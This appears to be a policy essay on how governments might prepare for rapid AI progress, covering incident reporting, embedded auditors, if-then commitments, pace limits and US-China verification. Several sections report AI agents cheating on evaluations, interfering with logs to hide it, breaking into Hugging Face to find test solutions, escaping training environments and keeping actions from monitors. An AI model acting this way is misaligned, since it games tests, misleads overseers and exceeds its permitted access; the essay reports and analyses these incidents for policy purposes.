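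Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI to the tobacco industry's long campaign to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. The comparison is imperfect because the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but there is no such evidence for some of the dangers people fear from AI. Casper and colleagues also draw their examples from warnings that proved right, and a legislator who hears a new warning can't know whether it will also prove right.

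Casper and colleagues' practical proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. They separate rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label is the second. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require the label sooner. If the danger turns out not to exist, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. Critics fear that the paperwork will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. Newsom himself accepted a version of this approach in 2025, when he signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

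Many people who want evidence first would accept such rules. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues found their plan too vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Advocates of evidence-based policy have since become more specific. They now ask governments to encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also supports more reporting by leading developers.

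Deciding what to do is harder if the information remains inconclusive, but if-then commitments may help. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure once a specified capability or event is observed. People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts can guide policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimates of the probability of disaster from AGI meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies never failing.

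An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, illustrates their approach. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described it to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system directed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. That precaution didn't require a forecast of AI progress, although Gaudette added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

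Resilience is a good answer to harms society can recover from but, like learning from use, it helps less against a seizure of power or a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to estimate probabilities, but governments can't entirely avoid doing so. A government that rejects an expensive precaution is still guessing that the danger is too small to justify it.

### The case for restraint

One objection to acting early is that slowing AI would kill people by delaying its benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023, calling deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. The vaccine meeting shows that he has a point, since more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid each day while the regulator waited. MacAskill and Moorhouse share some of this concern, warning that regulation could limit the wealth AI creates and noting that richer societies tend to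 spend more on safety. But Andreessen's argument applies to rules that keep useful AI from people, and a duty to report an escaped AI agent would delay few cures.

Rules may also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would let them capture the industry. LeCun had a stake in the matter, because Meta was giving its models away and would have suffered from limits on open models. His worry is still reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small one can't. Rules that apply only above a certain development cost reduce this problem, though Casper and colleagues concede that cost is a poor guide to danger.

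Leicht thinks disruption from AI will make governments receptive to drastic measures, and he worries that hasty nationalisation could concentrate power permanently. Emergency measures have become permanent before. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 of the new surveillance powers set to expire at the end of 2005, and later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is therefore a weaker safeguard if legislators are still afraid when it arrives. This is an argument against broad emergency powers, but also against waiting, because legislators can write narrower powers before a crisis than during one.

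Competition with China is the argument heard most often in Washington. At the September hearing, the Republican senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." The Democrat Gary Peters also feared a competitive disadvantage if China didn't impose similar limits. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. Casper and colleagues' comparison of national rules gives his view some support. By February 2025, China required developers to register models and label AI-generated content, while the United States required neither. But many Chinese rules are about political content, so they are weak evidence of whether China would slow down for safety. Ernst's objection is strong against a pause by one country, but incident reporting would hardly affect an American lead.

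### Waiting for an accident

Some advocates of strict AI policy admit that their proposals have no chance today, but expect a visible accident to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht calls this plan risky and compares it to the Maginot Line. German rhetoric in the early 1930s alarmed France into strengthening its border forts, but France had prepared for the wrong attack, and in 1940 the German army went around the forts.

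Leicht, writing before the July break-in, saw several ways a wake-up call could fail. A near-miss might attract little attention. Jobs might disappear so gradually that no single month's losses made headlines. People might not realise that AI was involved in an attack until long after the public had lost interest. An accident might concern a minor problem, such as faked videos, and lead to laws that do nothing about larger ones. He expected the first big shock to influence politics most, because parties would have taken their positions by the time of the next.

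### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 tested these predictions. Liu reports testimony by Chris Painter of METR that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated over a message board were part of an evaluation with about 10,000 agents. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests, for example by interfering with logs.

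IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. Its investigators believe the agents guessed that the company might host the solutions to their tests and went looking for them. Working from an outside computer, the agents exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One exposed passwords and other credentials, and the other let them run their own code. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over five days, roughly half of which the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to such tests.

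The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long attack that nobody asked for, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about a lasting loss of control, since the damage was small and people stopped the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face also showed that safety measures can hinder defenders. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the safeguards in closed AI models prevented his company from using them to analyse the attack. The company had to switch to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about restricting powerful AI, although Wolf acknowledged that the features that make open models useful to defenders also help attackers.

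### Did the alarm work?

Two of the failures that Leicht feared did not happen. The attack received a lot of attention even though the damage was minor. People also learned quickly that AI was responsible, because Hugging Face's security team noticed an unusual pattern of simultaneous attempts and OpenAI disclosed its part that same month. But Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most victims would, OpenAI had records of its own test, and a criminal using AI would be unlikely to admit it.

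California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. This doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the figures are right, they support Casper and colleagues' complaint that companies control the evidence.

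In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and monitoring its agents more closely. The complaint alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes but did not stop the run for another two hours. That was faster than in July, but software can do a lot in two hours.

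Congress responded with questions and proposals. In July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). It would require organisations to keep track of the agents they use, but the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. It mainly covers agents that organisations deploy, whereas the July attack came from a developer's own tests, so to that extent the bill resembles Leicht's Maginot Line. Its supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks, which might gain customers from it.

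Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI that month (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the hearing on 30 September. Meanwhile, American officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members formed a group that will investigate AI failures and help Congress respond. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. But a scandal involving Nvidia had drawn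 much of the attention to chip sales to China, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. As Leicht warned, chance events help decide which part of AI policy moves first.

On 1 December, four and a half months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Congress was still working on its bills. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling of software quality takes the same amount of time. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would give officials another year to write the standards. The attack may still lead to good laws in 2027, but Congress has not shown that it can respond to an accident as fast as an intelligence explosion would require.

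### Facts and values in the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that AI companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. Someone who believes him has less reason to wait for the next study than someone who expects AI to spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. People also disagree about how much damage society could repair. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents warning shots and feared that we may not be so lucky next time. Someone who favors waiting can reply that trial and error worked in July, because the harm was limited and developers learned from it. Both views fit what happened, but they differ on whether future failures will be as easy to contain.

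Another factual question is how well people can design rules in advance. MacAskill thinks we can already identify some useful institutions, while Leicht expects most detailed plans for superintelligence to miss what matters. Policymakers could learn about this from rules they have already passed, for instance by checking whether incident reports led anyone to prevent a later accident.

People who agree on all of this could still disagree about whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or regulators should have to show that it is dangerous. In the United States, a company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but it can sell most other consumer products unless a regulator finds them dangerous. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, wants AI to remain under existing law until researchers understand its marginal risk, meaning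 the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Others would treat the most powerful models more like medicines. Evidence about how reversible the harm is can narrow this disagreement, but it can't settle how much freedom developers should have while the reversibility is still unknown.

Two legislators could accept the same estimates of how much a rule that delays AI's benefits would harm patients today and how much it would protect people not yet born, and still vote differently because they disagree about whose interests count. The answer in Bostrom's calculation depends on the same question.

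## Which early measures are worth taking even if the forecasts are wrong?

People who disagree about how fast AI will advance, or about whose interests count most, can still agree on a measure that does little harm if no sudden change comes. Four questions help to find such measures:

1. How much would it cost if AI advanced gradually?
2. How long would it take to put in place?
3. Could people undo it if it turned out to be a mistake?
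4. Would it work if rival companies or countries refused to take part?

The cost of early measures matters most to people who doubt the forecasts, but many of these measures do some good even if AI causes no sudden disruption. Incident reports, for example, help companies fix ordinary faults.

Work on a measure that takes five years to prepare has to begin long before anyone knows whether the measure is needed, while work on one that takes three months can wait for more evidence. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for measures that cost little and take a long time to prepare.

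| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Cost without a sudden shift | Time to set up | Easy to undo? | Works without rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated AI research | Some state law, some voluntary | Low | Months | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors inside companies | Voluntary | Fairly low | Months | Yes | Yes |
| If-then commitments | Mostly voluntary | Low | Months | Often too easy | Partly |
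| Limits on pace, or a ban | Proposal | High | Possibly years | Uncertain | Mostly not |
| Tools to verify agreements | Research | Low | Years | Yes | Research only |
| Emergency plans and income support | Partly in place | Low until used | Months to years | Plans yes, payments less so | Yes |
| Agreements that expire | Proposal for AI | Low | Varies | Yes, by design | Laws yes, treaties no |

### Seeing inside the companies

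Governments can't tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun if only AI companies know how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report this, along with how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and computing power to run AI systems that do research. Economists could then use reported figures for the division of spending, instead of guesses, when they estimate how likely an explosion is.

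Some reporting is already compulsory. Under California's 2025 law, the largest developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report. A company could probably obey both state laws without telling anyone how much of its research is done by AI.

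Several leading companies already track some of these figures, so a duty to report them would add little work, and legislators could repeal it if the figures proved useless. The main danger is a leak. A rival government would also want to know if one company's research had sped up tenfold, and might respond with sabotage. Confidential reports are therefore safer than publication for the most sensitive figures.

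Auditors could check whether the figures are true. Chan and colleagues suggest placing them inside some AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a voluntary version, in which a team from METR has access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can ask them to leave customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture out of their reports, but it can't block the reports. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

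OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Outside reviews have already found problems. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, discovered that agents could keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

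An auditor may also depend too much on the company it audits. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The companies now largely decide for themselves how much access auditors get and how independent they must be, but a law could set both.

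Six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each would monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. But the accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

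On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty under it.

### Promises to stop later

An if-then commitment requires little until its trigger occurs. In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known one in AI, promising to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their abilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

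A company that stops alone loses customers, and if its rivals are less careful, the world may be no safer. This is a reasonable argument for changing the policy, but it applies to almost any promise by one company to slow down. Anthropic could also cancel its promise whenever it wanted. Early measures are usually better when they are easy to undo, but that weakens a promise meant to be kept under pressure.

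OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, after accidents had already happened. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote in August that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

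OpenAI paused training again after another agent escaped in September. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October.

A company can therefore pause briefly without its rivals' consent. This would be harder during an intelligence explosion. If all the leading companies were advancing at ten times today's pace, a rival would make as much progress during an 11-day pause as it now makes in 110 days. That is nearly the four-month gap between the best closed models and the best open ones.

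A better promise would bind several companies at once. Each could agree to pause a certain kind of research, provided the others did too, if an outside auditor found, for instance, that an AI system had evaded its monitoring. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they could negotiate this agreement. They might need permission from competition authorities, because the law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

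### Limits on the pace of development

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

A government could also set the pace by law. Chan and colleagues suggest it might let companies expand automated research only if they monitor it well, or require them to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill also proposes compulsory safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI. He advises a leading country not to pool its companies' chips once an intelligence explosion has begun, because pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

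If AI would have advanced gradually anyway, strict limits would delay medicines and other benefits for little gain. Isolated test networks might cause only a short delay, but a low cap on capability growth could hold those benefits back much longer. Regulators would also need to measure capability before they could cap it. Even an adaptive speed limit would depend on data that companies don't yet have to report.

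A limit on growth can also preserve the companies' ranking. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a rival's is 60. If each may grow by at most 20 per cent a year, the rival can't get above 60 per cent of the leader's level while the leader grows at the limit. Under a fixed cap of 120, a rival growing by 20 per cent a year would reach the cap in about four years. The leader therefore has a reason to lobby for a growth limit rather than a fixed cap.

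Officials who can slow research could abuse that power to help a favoured company, as Chan and colleagues fear. For example, an official could approve that company's safeguards in a week and spend six months examining everyone else's. Chan and colleagues estimate that software quality doubles about every 4.5 months, so its competitors would fall more than one doubling behind without any formal ban. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would make this harder. Legislators could also withhold the power to stop research from officials who buy AI for the government.

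VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang himself proposed developing AI that gives people more autonomy.

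If losing control of AI would be permanent, a ban on superintelligence has an important advantage over tests because it doesn't rely on a dangerous system failing them. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. Lawmakers could instead ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, which inspectors might estimate from chips and electricity use. That limit would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted training run could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the limit was set.

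A ban in one country would also leave its rivals free to continue. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so a worldwide ban has little chance while he is president.

### Checking an agreement with China

MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very rapid intelligence explosion, because people already in power have much to lose from a new world order. Each country would still be tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down, so the agreement is more likely to hold if each would quickly detect cheating by the other.

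Suppose two countries each get 3 per period if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Once a country detects cheating, both race from then on. If each values the next period at 0.8 times the present one, keeping the agreement is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15. Cheating is worth 14.8 if it goes undetected for three periods and 16.8 if it goes undetected for four, so a fourth undetected period makes cheating worth more than keeping the agreement.

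MacAskill expects spies to detect an acceleration quickly. That is plausible for new power stations and chip factories, but progress in software is harder to see from outside. Better tools could help. For example, a device attached to AI chips might record how much computation went into training without revealing the model. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research into such methods. Funding this research is one of the safest early measures, because it is cheap, needs no rival's consent and can be stopped at any time. The research also takes years, which is a reason to start early. Using the tools would still require an agreement. A government might also misuse them at home, since a device that monitors every large data centre could help it control companies it dislikes.

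MacAskill also considers an agreement in which China lets the United States lead, in return for a share of the benefits and protection of its sovereignty. He argues that the United States should prefer a certain 80 per cent of the very large benefits to an 80 per cent chance of all of them. The average amount is the same, but extra wealth matters less to a country that already has plenty. Because the agreement could still leave one country with overwhelming power, he prefers plans that spread power among companies within the leading country, a coalition of democracies, or the whole world.

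Actual talks are far less ambitious. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would meet by November for a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before November's summit in Shenzhen that its aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the summit, Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that Washington had moved to tighten its chip restrictions only days before.

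After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so an inspector would have no agreed text to check behaviour against. The incident channel has a clearer use, because it could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, and it would cost little.

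### Emergency plans and income support

A government can prepare for its own emergencies without anyone else's consent. Chan and colleagues recommend planning for large job losses, instability between states and a loss of control over AI. A plan for a loss of control might settle who can order a data centre to disconnect and whom to call there at night. A small team could draft this plan in months, and it might also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack.

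In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials would still have to turn its findings into workable plans.

Income support takes time to prepare. When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, many American states had computer systems too old to calculate a separate supplement for each unemployed person. Congress therefore gave everyone on unemployment benefit the same extra $600 a week, which left many with more than they had earned at work. Governments could modernise these systems now, and the upgrades would help in the next ordinary recession even if AI caused no sudden job losses.

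Legislators could also write an if-then commitment into law that sets in advance when extra payments start. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. However, a national trigger can miss local damage. The China shock eliminated about 200,000 US jobs a year, just over 0.1 per cent of the workforce, which is too few to set off such a trigger by itself. A trigger designed for AI would also have to track particular regions, occupations and age groups. People come to depend on such payments, so legislators should decide from the start how the payments will end.

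### Agreements that end by themselves

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. This would be especially useful for questions nobody can answer yet, such as what rights AI systems should have. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation.

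AI rules may need shorter terms. If progress sped up tenfold, a 20-year term would span two centuries of change at today's pace. MacAskill mentions that a term could instead end after a certain amount of computation, so it would end sooner if AI development sped up.

His main precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating definitive ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes and lost its majority under the definitive agreements. A country that is behind in AI might likewise accept American leadership of a joint project for a few years if it could renegotiate afterwards.

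The United States could not have used communications satellites to dominate the other members of Intelsat, but the country leading a joint AI project might become strong enough during the agreement's first term to ignore its expiry date. Weaker members would then need to have something the leader couldn't do without. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have such leverage now because they make advanced chips or supply essential parts of the process. MacAskill suggests that America's democratic allies strengthen this position by building more data centres and chip factories of their own.
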